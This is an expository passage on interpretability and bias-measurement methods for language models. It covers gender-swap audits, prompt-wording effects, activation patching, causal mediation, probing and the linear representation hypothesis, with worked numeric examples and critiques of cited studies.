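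| Edit | DeepSeek-V3.1, answers changed | Ratio | Gemini-3-Flash, answers changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Gender and name, but with name, age and gender then removed from both versions | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.22 |

DeepSeek's flip rates are nearly the same in all four rows. In the last row, the two texts should be identical, going by the description of the procedure, because the name, age and gender were removed. If they were, DeepSeek changed 11.9% of its answers with no change in the prompt, and most of its flips in the other rows may be ordinary variation between runs. Young and Matthews measured this variation directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers changed when they submitted the same prompt twice.

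Random variation should affect male and female versions equally, so it can't easily explain a ratio of 2.15. For patients with chest pain, DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the male version in only 10. Changing the gender word alone also produced a clear imbalance, while changing to another name of the same gender did not. DeepSeek's answers therefore depend systematically on gender, although its flip rates barely show it. The larger ratio for the combined swap suggests that a gendered name adds to the effect of the gender word.

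Gemini's results are harder to interpret because changing the gender and the name separately flipped more answers than changing both together. The separate swaps ran on a different hosting service from the combined swap, and differences between the services may have added flips. So Gemini's ratio of 1.00 for the gender word alone is weak evidence that the word has no effect.

### Gender by definition and gender by stereotype

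A shift can have more than one cause even when it clearly exceeds the effect of a paraphrase. Changing "nurse" to "man" makes "he" more likely both because "man" is male by definition and because the stereotype that links nurses with women no longer applies. Researchers have also used this swap to study a model's internal components.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a test set that separates knowledge of a word's gender meaning from gender stereotypes. "The woman is nice, isn't" should continue with "she" because of what "woman" means, but after "The nurse is nice, isn't", "she" is only the stereotypical continuation. For prompts like these, they compared the next-token probabilities of the expected gendered word, its opposite and a neutral word such as "they".

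In Llama 3.1 8B, when the gender followed from the meaning, the expected word averaged 91.5% of the total of the three probabilities and the opposite word 7.2%. When the gender was only a stereotype, the shares were 67.7% and 28.9%. The model favoured the stereotypical word, but much less strongly than a word required by the meaning. An audit that mixed the two kinds of prompt would overstate how strongly the model stereotypes.

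To find out whether the model processes the two kinds separately, Veloso and Schütze identified the neurons (individual numerical units inside a model) that contributed most to stereotypical predictions and set the top 50 to zero. The share of the stereotypical word fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the share of the correct word in the factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. A benchmark with only stereotypes would have shown a successful reduction of bias but not the damage to the model's knowledge of English.

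They also compared circuits, the parts of a model that are enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. Circuits for stereotypical predictions worked well on factual ones, and vice versa, so the two kinds of knowledge seem to share many components, at least in the two models tested (7 and 8 billion parameters). This makes it hard to separate the stereotypical and factual effects of replacing "nurse" with "man". Swapping one occupation for another, such as "nurse" for "professor", or one gender word for another, such as "woman" for "man", is easier to interpret.

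### Adjectives that tell a model how to write

The experiments on Bias-in-Bios and GKnow used next-token probabilities. On MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues calculated divergences from next-token probabilities and flip rates from generated answers. The EQUITRIAGE results come from the urgency levels in the models' written answers. An adjective in an instruction, such as "enthusiastic" in a request for an article, can affect the whole text, and little of that effect is visible in the first token.

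Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, compared the effects of such adjectives with what people expect. Their method, TED, represents the effect of each adjective as a vector. The model first writes a text with the adjective in the prompt, for example an enthusiastic article about cats. The next step uses the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and calculates which change in the internal vector for its first word would do most to make the enthusiastic article more probable. With w for the adjective, x for a plain prompt and e for the vector of its first word,

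v(w) = average over prompts x of the gradient, with respect to e, of log P(text written with w | x)

Two adjectives count as similar for the model if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. In Llama 3 8B, "cynical" was closer to "investigative" than to "negative".

Human annotators then judged whether a request for one quality should also produce the other. Jones and colleagues looked for pairs on which the model and the annotators disagreed, and tested them on new prompts. GPT-4 compared texts written with the adjective to texts written without it. It rated Llama 3's "enthusiastic" texts more dishonest than the plain ones 97% of the time, and its "humorous" texts more inaccurate 100% of the time. In one enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, Llama 3 wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life.

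The 97% figure means that GPT-4 rated nearly all these texts as more dishonest than the plain versions, not that they were seriously dishonest. GPT-4 may have mistaken exaggeration for dishonesty in some cases, though in a sample of comparisons where human judges were unanimous, it agreed with them 97% of the time.

The design has no matched paraphrase, since the adjective is added to the plain prompt. The closest thing to a control is a set of pairs that Jones and colleagues chose only because annotators didn't expect the two qualities to go together. With Llama 3, the unexpected quality increased in 48.1% of these comparisons on average, against 79.7% for the pairs that TED selected, so much of the effect is not specific to the selected pairs. Adding almost any adjective seems to change a text in ways that GPT-4 can describe with a negative word.

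Jones and colleagues suggest replacing "enthusiastic" with "energetic" to avoid the problem. Comparing articles written from prompts containing each word would be a stricter test. Both prompts would contain an adjective, and the two adjectives have similar meanings, so any remaining difference in honesty would be easier to attribute to "enthusiastic" itself.

### Wrong or right, oppose or support

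Evaluative words in a question can also affect a model's recorded opinions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) asked eight recent models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. The questions used several concept pairs, including wrong/right, incorrect/correct and oppose/support. The study counted the judgements in the models' generated replies and did not use their token probabilities.

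In one format, the models chose between two lettered statements, such as one opposing and one supporting what a character did. This gave each story a score, and Huang and colleagues compared the profiles of scores across all the stories between conditions. With the language fixed, the median correlation between profiles was 0.82 when only the concept pair changed and 0.72 when only the model changed, so the wording of the moral question affected the results almost as much as the choice of model.

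Some of this difference reflects a real difference in meaning, since people can find an act wrong without actively opposing it. Random variation also lowers these correlations, because a profile from a single concept pair uses fewer replies than an average over several. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from meaning and how much from wording. A matched paraphrase of each question would help separate the two.

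Switching between the two words of one pair is a cleaner test, because "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" ask for the same judgement. Huang and colleagues calculated the share of replies that judged the act wrong after each question. With q1 for the share after "wrong?" and q2 for the share after "right?", they defined

judgement = (q1 + q2) / 2

bias = (q1 − q2) / 2

Suppose 60% of the replies to "wrong?" are "yes" and 82% of the replies to "right?" are "no". The judgement score is then 0.71 and the bias is −0.11. The average bias for yes/no answers to plain questions was also −0.11, and the models favoured "no" in every combination of model and language. A researcher who asked only "wrong?" could therefore record quite a different opinion from one who asked only "right?".

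When choosing between lettered statements, models were more likely to pick the one that contained the word in the question. Changing "wrong" to "right" in the question changes which statement contains the word, so this tendency becomes part of the preference shift, much as the effect of a misleading prime does. A uniform tendency to answer "no" would cancel when the shift is calculated.

Negative questions cause a further problem because they can make "yes" ambiguous. After "Do you not agree with what he did?", "yes" can mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's correct, I don't agree". Huang and colleagues counted "yes" as agreement with the word named in the question, then had another model judge the complete sentence. The two readings conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. The complete sentences still gave nearly the same story profile as answers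 in an unrestricted format, with a median correlation of 0.94. So in most of these conflicts, the model expressed the same opinion with a different opening word.

Even small differences in phrasing affected which reading "yes" and "no" followed. In English, they followed the first reading in 99% of replies to questions beginning "Don't you think", but in only 22% of replies to questions beginning "Do you not agree" or similar phrases.

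A substitution test that inserts "not" into a question and measures the log-odds of "yes" over "no" could therefore show a large shift, or even a flip, with no change in the model's judgement. The preference-shift calculation can't correct for this because it assumes each candidate means the same thing after both prompts. Lettered statements avoid the ambiguity, and their profiles for negative and plain questions had a median correlation of 0.95.

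## Patching activations between the two versions of a prompt

The preference shift measures how much a prediction changes when "cold" replaces "hot", but not which parts of the model produce the change. Two models could have the same shift of 4.4 and produce it in quite different ways. Activation patching is a method for finding these parts. The experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from the run on one version of the prompt into the run on the other, and checks how much this restores the original preference.

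### Three runs and a ratio

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits for the next token.

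For the soup prompt, patching works like this:

1. Run the original prompt, with "hot", and store the activations. The preference for "cool" over "warm" is L = 3.00.
2. Run the swapped prompt, with "cold". Now L = −1.39.
3. Run the swapped prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the "hot" run. The later layers compute their results from the altered value. Suppose that L = 0.80.

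The usual summary is the share of the lost preference that the patch restores:

R = (L patched − L swapped) / (L original − L swapped)

Here R = (0.80 + 1.39) / (3.00 + 1.39), or about 0.5. The denominator is the preference shift S, so this patch restores about half of the shift. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference, but it can also be negative or greater than 1. When S is close to zero, as it should be for synonyms, R becomes unreliable because dividing by a tiny number magnifies small fluctuations.

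Some results are certain before the experiment. A patch at any position before the swapped word gives R = 0, because the two runs are identical up to that word. Replacing the input vector of "cold" with that of "hot" gives R = 1, because it recreates the original prompt. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer also gives R = 1, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. Only the results of other patches are informative. If patches at the swapped word stop raising R around layer 15, and patches at the final position start raising it there, the model has probably moved the relevant information to the final position by that layer.

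The values of R for different components don't have to add up to 1. Suppose two attention heads both carry the information that the soup is hot, and either is enough to make the model prefer "cool". Copying either head's activation into the "cold" run then gives R = 1, so the two values add up to 2.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an early application of this idea to language models. It adapted a method that medical researchers use when a treatment works in more than one way. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches might affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, the swapped word corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

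Their main example replaces "nurse" with "man" before a pronoun.

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

With y for the ratio in the last column, they define the total effect of the swap as

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives about 4.5, which is the size of the preference shift.

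The two scales rank single prompts in the same order, but their averages can differ a lot. If a second prompt had a total effect of 1, meaning the odds doubled, the average total effect of the two prompts would be about 47, almost entirely because of "nurse". The average shift would be 2.6, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 14.

Vig and colleagues split the total effect by varying the text and the mediator separately. The direct effect is the change when the text changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change when the text stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had after the swap. Measuring either effect requires patching. The soup example needs a fourth run, with "hot" in the prompt and the component's activation from the "cold" run. Suppose L = 2.00 in this run.

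| Word in the prompt | Source of the component's activation | L |
|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | 3.00 |
| hot | cold | 2.00 |
| cold | hot | 0.80 |
| cold | cold | −1.39 |

On the log-odds scale, the total effect of the swap is −4.39, the direct effect is 0.80 − 3.00 = −2.20, and the indirect effect is 2.00 − 3.00 = −1.00. The direct and indirect effects add up to −3.20, which leaves a remainder of −1.19. This remainder is an interaction with the same four-term form as the preference shift. It arises when the effect of the component's activation depends on what the rest of the model is computing.

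The direction of the patch therefore matters. Copying activations from the "hot" run into the "cold" run restores 50% of the shift, but copying from "cold" into "hot" removes only 23% of it. The example of the two redundant heads is the extreme case. Copying one head's activation into the "cold" run restores the whole shift, while the reverse patch changes nothing because the other head still carries "hot".

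Vig and colleagues applied the method mainly to several sizes of GPT-2. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, and some of them strengthened each other's effects. To their surprise, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

They also found larger total effects in larger models, possibly because these learn more bias from their training text. But replacing "nurse" with "man" compares a word that is female by stereotype with one that is male by definition. Because y(man) is in the numerator of the total effect, a model that predicts "he" more strongly after "man" would show a larger effect even if its predictions about nurses were the same.

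### Replacing a word or adding noise

The second run can instead keep the key word and add random noise to its input vector to obscure which word it is. Patching in activations from the clean run then shows which ones restore the prediction. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar word and found that the two often identified different parts of the model as important.

One comparison tested recall of facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise to trace factual recall to the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with word replacement. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise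 as with word replacement.

They also used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this task, so they could check their results against it. One head in the first layer helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. When they used noise, this head appeared to make the prediction worse. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise had disabled the head, since it reads the noisy input vector directly. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" leaves an ordinary sentence in which a name still occurs twice, so the same mechanism can still work with the names' roles reversed.

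They recommend word replacement for this reason, though they don't claim that results from noise are wrong in general. On some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Neither method found the whole mechanism in the sentences about John and Mary. Three heads copy the right name into the prediction, but no test that used probabilities or logit differences identified more than one of them.

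Replacing the word also suits the logit difference, which they prefer to probability as a measure, because the swapped prompt has its own correct answer. "The Colosseum is in" should be followed by "Rome", which can be compared with "Paris", whereas a noisy version of "Eiffel Tower" has no particular answer to use as the second candidate.

A more recent experiment suggests that noise and words differ in kind, not just in strength. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) took school mathematics questions and either replaced one digit with a random word or added noise to the digit's input vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two changes moved the input about equally far. For the same distance, the squared change in the model's state at the end of the prompt was 10 to 25 times as large with the word as with the noise. In Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers several times over, it was 38 to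 373 times as large.

The effect of the word was also highly nonlinear. Shalev Merin measured how the final state responded to tiny changes in the digit's input vector, then extrapolated to a full replacement. The predicted change was 4.5 to 15 times too small, and its direction was unrelated to the actual one. For noise, the predicted direction was roughly right, with cosines of 0.38 to 0.68, where 1 means identical directions.

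So the slope at the original word can be a poor guide to what happens when another word replaces it, which is a reason for caution about methods that use gradients instead of running a real swap. TED, the method for comparing instruction adjectives, relies on such gradients, although its predictions were then tested on real texts. The measurement of nonlinearity covered only 24 questions, replaced digits with random words, and used the state at the last token as its outcome rather than a preference between next tokens. The effect of swapping closely related words, such as "hot" and "cold", might be less nonlinear.

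### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Patching can also copy less than a whole activation. If a model encodes temperature along one direction in activation space, the experimenter can copy just the position along that direction and leave everything else in place. With h for a component's activation and v for a vector of length 1 along the direction,

h patched = h cold + (v·h hot − v·h cold) v

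where v·h is the position of h along v. Such a patch seems to offer more precise evidence about a concept. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can change the output in the expected way through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

A component with only two numbers can produce the problem. Suppose the first number is 4 for "hot" and −4 for "cold", but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is 0 for both words, although later parts would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

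Copying the whole activation from the "hot" run changes (−4, 0) to (4, 0). The output stays the same because only the disconnected number has changed, so R = 0. Now let v be the diagonal between the two directions, (1, 1)/√2. The positions of "hot" and "cold" along it differ by 8/√2, so the patch adds (4, 4) and produces (0, 4). The output changes because the dormant second number is now 4, whereas it is 0 in both unpatched runs. The difference between "hot" and "cold" comes from the disconnected number, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant one, but if the output changes towards "cool", an experimenter could easily conclude that the diagonal encodes temperature.

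Researchers are likely to find such directions because they often search for whichever direction has the largest effect when patched. The risk is especially high in the inner activations of MLP layers, because each layer compresses a long inner vector into a shorter output, so many directions in the inner vector have no effect on later computation. In the sentences about John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found a single direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also linked the problem to fact editing. Editing a model's weights can change its answer by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model doesn't store the fact in those weights.

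The algebra also fits a more charitable reading, in which the component represents temperature along two directions whose effects on the output normally cancel, and the patch merely disturbs that balance. In the example, these directions are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which both distinguish "hot" from "cold". Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they find this one implausible for real models. They argue that it would require nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information to contain such a cancelling pair.

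A useful check is to patch the whole component as well as the single direction. If the direction restores most of the preference and the whole activation restores none, the model was probably not using that direction as the patch implies. This check can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate when one changes, so patching a whole component may have no effect even when the component matters. Makelov and colleagues also give a successful case from the same task, in which a direction in the residual stream did encode the positions of the names. Further experiments on the mechanism supported that conclusion. They consider the residual stream less prone to misleading results from patching a single direction.

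### Information that is present but unused

Before patching, researchers often check whether an activation contains a piece of information. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the information from the activation. Shalev Merin found that a probe can miss information that minimal pairs detect easily.

Shalev Merin made ten copies of each mathematics question, identical except for the last digit of one number, and recorded the model's state at the last token of each prompt. A standard probe predicted the digit from the state for one copy. A second probe used that state minus the average over the ten copies, which removes everything the copies share. Both were tested on questions outside their training data. The table gives the range of accuracy across layers, or across repeated passes in the two Ouro models. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

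| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 |

More training data narrowed the gap between the standard and minimal-pair probes but did not close it. With about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe scored 0.52. This was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the minimal-pair probe scored 0.86 on questions from the same test set.

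The digit is hard to find because it makes little difference. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten copies of a question varied only 5% to 7% as much as different questions did. Subtracting each question's average removes the variation between questions, much as the preference shift removes whatever affects both versions of a prompt equally. The comparison isn't quite fair to the standard probe, because the other probe needs all ten copies. It therefore shows that the digit is present, but doesn't show that the digit could be read from a single new prompt.

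The presence of information also doesn't mean that the model uses it. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a nearby park and varied the colour of the benches. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe could still identify the colour almost perfectly at the end of the prompt.

A patching experiment in Qwen2.5-7B distinguished more clearly between information that can be read from the model's state and information that affects its answer. The prompt asked for the capital of the country in which a given city is located, without naming the country. Copying the whole state at the city's last token from a prompt about a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases, for patches in layers 4 to 12. The country was also readable at the last token of the prompt, where a simple classifier could identify it with an accuracy of at least 0.92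 from layer 12 onwards, but the same kind of patch had no effect there up to layer 20.

Patching only the part of the activation that encodes the country, at the city's token, changed the answer in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Patching the whole activation changed it in 85%, and patching a random part of the same size changed it in almost none. The whole-activation result makes a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation.

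The choice of prompts also affects what a patch can detect. In another experiment, the model had to work out a sub-answer b from two digits, then add it to or subtract it from a third number, k, without writing b down. Suppose k = 1 and b = 5 in one prompt, and k = 2 and b = 4 in the other, so both answers are 6. If the model carries b forward separately, copying it from the second prompt into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either prompt.

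Shalev Merin used pairs of prompts with the same answer and patched all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer position, in every layer. This produced the predicted answer in at most 0.3% of pairs, while patching the token of the digit that differed produced it in about 90%. But because both prompts had the same answer, these pairs couldn't show whether the model had already worked out the answer and was carrying it forward. In pairs with different answers, the five-position patch produced the other prompt's answer in about 8% of cases.

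### Ambiguous words

Ambiguous words allow the reverse of the substitution test, in which the word stays the same and the context changes its meaning. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They report that a model's representations of the two meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers and become more alike in the late ones, while the predictions keep diverging. They used patching to argue that the late representations still determine the prediction.

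How to interpret the patching result depends on where in the sentence it was measured, and the paper's printed example is misleading about this. It pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so a model that reads from left to right has exactly the same state at "bank" in both, in every layer. Copying that state from one sentence to the other can't change anything.

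The supplementary list of sentences resolves most of the problem. It doesn't include the printed pair. Its sentences for "bank" are "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", which differ before the ambiguous word. So do the pairs that passed the selection for at least one model. One candidate pair began "Please follow me" and "Please follow my account", which are identical through "follow", and no model's final set included it. Its exclusion makes sense if Scott and colleagues patched the ambiguous word, as their description states, and read the prediction for the next word. A pair had to produce clearly different predictions to qualify, and at "follow" the predictions would have been identical.

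The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings. Distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states, so 0 means they point in the same direction. Overlap is the share of the ten most probable next tokens that are also in the top ten for the prompt the activation came from. Each cell lists the values for early, middle and late layers, in that order.

| Model | Distance between the two uses | Overlap after patching |
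|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.77–0.79, 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28–0.34, 0.73–0.78, 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23–0.24, 0.66–0.69, 0.95 |

The high overlap in late layers is nearly guaranteed. The model computes its prediction for the next word from the state at the current one, so a patch after the last layer replaces the prediction completely, and a patch a few layers earlier leaves little computation that could restore the original. The low overlap in early layers is also unsurprising, because the input vector for "bank" is the same in both sentences and the model has not yet added much context. The selection rule also allowed unpatched pairs to have an overlap of up to 0.4. The results for the middle layers are more informative because they show that the state at the ambiguous word already contains most of what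 distinguishes the two predictions by that point.

The patch may carry grammar as well as meaning, because many pairs change the word's grammatical role, as in "She broke her arm" and "They decided to arm". A noun and a verb lead to different next words whatever they mean. Scott and colleagues found larger distances for the ambiguous words than for ordinary words in reordered sentences, but they made this comparison only for distances in Llama.

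The first experiment used a different set of sentences. For all three models, the final set pairs "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" with "They have a cast for healing". The sentences in each pair are identical through the ambiguous word, so the distance and the difference in predictions at that word should both be zero, and the pairs should have failed the selection. Either the list is wrong or these pairs were measured at another position. Two pairs out of about 160 would hardly change the averages.

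The size of the divergence in predictions raises a bigger doubt. Scott and colleagues got a prediction from every layer by multiplying the state by the matrix that the model uses to compute its final logits, a technique known as the logit lens. In GPT-2, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions rose from 2.08 in early layers to 16.45 in late ones. With natural logarithms, 16.45 means that tokens likely in one sentence are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other, which is hard to believe for the word after "bank".

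One possible cause is that they left out normalisation, which rescales the state before the model computes its logits. Their description of the method doesn't mention it. Without normalisation, the logits would grow as the layers add to the state, and the probabilities would become more extreme even if the underlying difference stayed the same. If they did leave it out, part of the reported divergence is an artefact. This would not affect the patching results, since they use the model's actual output.

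Two similar states can still lead to different predictions. For example, if the preference L between two candidates is five times a state's second number, then L is 5 for the state (10, 1) and −5 for (10, −1), a shift of 10, even though the cosine distance between the states is only 0.02. This happens because cosine distance treats all directions alike, while a preference between two tokens depends on only one direction. A small distance between the activations for "hot" and "cold" is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two words alike.

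## Semantic contrasts as directions in activation space

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each semantic contrast has its own direction in activation space. If so, replacing a male word with its female counterpart would change the activation in the same direction for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen".

The best-known example comes from word2vec, which gives each word a fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A language model uses its activations to predict the next token, so for these models the hypothesis has to connect directions with predictions.

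### From an activation difference to a preference shift

The connection is exact at the last step of the computation. Let h(x) be the activation at the final position of prompt x, after the last layer and any final rescaling. The model also has an output vector u_t for each token t in its vocabulary. It computes the token's logit by multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results, which gives the dot product h(x)·u_t. The continuation preference and the preference shift are therefore

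L(x) = h(x)·(u_a − u_b)

S = (h(x) − h(x'))·(u_a − u_b)

The shift is the dot product of the activation difference and the output-vector difference. In an invented model with two-dimensional vectors, the output vector is (2, 1) for "cool" and (2, −1) for "warm", so their difference is (0, 2).

| Prompt | h | Logit of "cool" | Logit of "warm" | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot soup | (3, 1.5) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
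| Cold soup | (2, −0.7) | 3.3 | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| Hot porridge | (8, 1.5) | 17.5 | 14.5 | 3.0 |

Replacing "hot" with "cold" changes the activation by (1, 2.2), so the log-odds shift by 1 × 0 + 2.2 × 2 = 4.4. Replacing "soup" with "porridge" changes the activation by about twice as much, but only in its first number. This raises both logits by 10 and leaves the preference unchanged. The same replacement could still affect other pairs. For example, if the output vector of "simmer" is (0, 1), its logit is 1.5 for both hot dishes, so the log-odds of "cool" over "simmer" rise by 10.

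The activations of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so for any one pair of candidates, changes in 4,095 independent directions have no effect on L. A change in a random direction typically shifts L only about 1/64 as much as an equally large change along the output-vector difference.

The formula applies only to the final activation. A change in an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers first, and Shalev Merin's word-replacement experiment showed how nonlinear the result can be.

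### A concept as a set of word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noted that researchers had used the term for three claims: that all word pairs that express a contrast differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can read the contrast from an activation, and that adding a vector to the activation can change the contrast without changing other concepts. They proved how these claims are related.

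In their framework, a concept is a property of the output that can vary on its own. Each concept has two values and is specified by a set of counterfactual word pairs, such as man/woman and king/queen for male⇒female. The output word must also determine the concept's value, as "king" determines that the value is male.

Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values are possible. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations of gender and language, so male⇒female and English⇒French are separable. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because the output can't be in French and Russian at once.

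On the output side, a concept has a direction g if the difference between the two output vectors is a positive multiple of g for every word pair. By the formula for L, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" are then both proportional to h·g, so g works as a probe for the concept. This result depends on the substantial assumption that the pairs share a direction.

A probe trained on ordinary text can also pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for French might partly detect whether a text is about men. The direction from word pairs avoids this because the two words in each pair differ only in the intended concept.

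### Separate directions for prompts and outputs

The input side has its own direction, v, which describes differences between prompts. Park and colleagues give the example prompts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The activation difference between two such prompts should be a positive multiple of v if changing the prompt affects the target concept but no concept separable from it.

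They prove that v must have a positive dot product with the concept's output direction, g, and a zero dot product with the output direction of every separable concept. Another two-dimensional example shows why v can differ from g. Suppose the output vector of "queen" minus that of "king" is g = (1, 0), and that of "roi" minus that of "king" is f = (1, 1). The input direction for gender is then v = (1, −1), since v·g = 1 and v·f = 0.

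Adding c times v to an activation changes the continuation preference to

L(x) + c v·(u_a − u_b)

The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise by c, while the log-odds of "roi" over "king" stay the same. Adding g instead would raise both, because g·f is also 1. The experimenter has to use the input direction to change the gender of the predicted word without making it French.

If replacing "he" with "she" changes the final activation only along v, the preference between "king" and "queen" should shift while the preference between "king" and "roi" stays the same. Replacing "hot" with "cold" is a harder case because it can change the dish or season the text describes as well as the temperature.

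One matrix can convert output directions into input directions. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns g into (1, −1), the input direction for gender, and f into (0, 1), the input direction for language. The same matrix defines a way of measuring angles under which g and f are perpendicular. Park and colleagues call this measure a causal inner product.

Comparing directions requires a new measure because ordinary angles are partly arbitrary. Multiplying the first number of every output vector by ten and dividing the first number of every final activation by ten changes the angles between vectors but leaves all logits, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. Predicting text well therefore doesn't give a model's cosine similarities a fixed meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) addresses the same issue and concludes that the hypothesis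 is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

To estimate the matrix, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their estimate is the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. Their proof also assumes as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, which would be 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. These assumptions still allow a range of matrices, and the researchers had no principled reason for choosing this one.

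### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts and between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. Both words had to be single tokens, which excluded "princess". For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two words' output vectors pointed the same way. For every concept except thing⇒part (pairs such as bus/seats), these differences matched the direction much better than differences between random word pairs.

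This supports the idea that the word pairs within many contrasts share a direction, but 17 of the 27 contrasts are between forms of the same word, such as accept/accepts or album/albums. The small⇒big contrast, whose 20 pairs include brief/long, comes closest to a general test of opposites. Since those pairs all represent one kind of opposition, the result doesn't show that hot/cold has the same direction as small⇒big.

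Used as a probe, the French⇒Spanish direction calculated from word pairs separated the model's activations for 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. As the theory predicts, the male⇒female direction did not separate them.

The intervention test used 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the input direction for male⇒female raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". Adding the capitalisation direction raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" without changing those of "queen" over "king", and adding the French⇒Spanish direction changed neither. With a large enough addition of the male⇒female direction, "queen" became the most probable word after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen"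 second.

Some of this success follows from the algebra. L is linear in the final activation, so adding a fixed vector must change the log-odds linearly. The estimated direction's small effect on the unrelated pair is the informative result.

Park and colleagues calculated the input directions from output vectors because prompts that differ in only one concept are hard to find. The experiments therefore don't show whether replacing a word in a prompt moves the activation along the predicted direction. They also don't cover the model's intermediate layers.

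The evidence from angles is weaker. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, challenges the conclusions drawn from this kind of geometry. The exceptions are more informative, because chance doesn't explain why related concepts, such as the different verb forms, have similar directions. The ordinary inner product also reflected meaning reasonably well for Llama 2, but for Gemma 2B only the causal inner product did.

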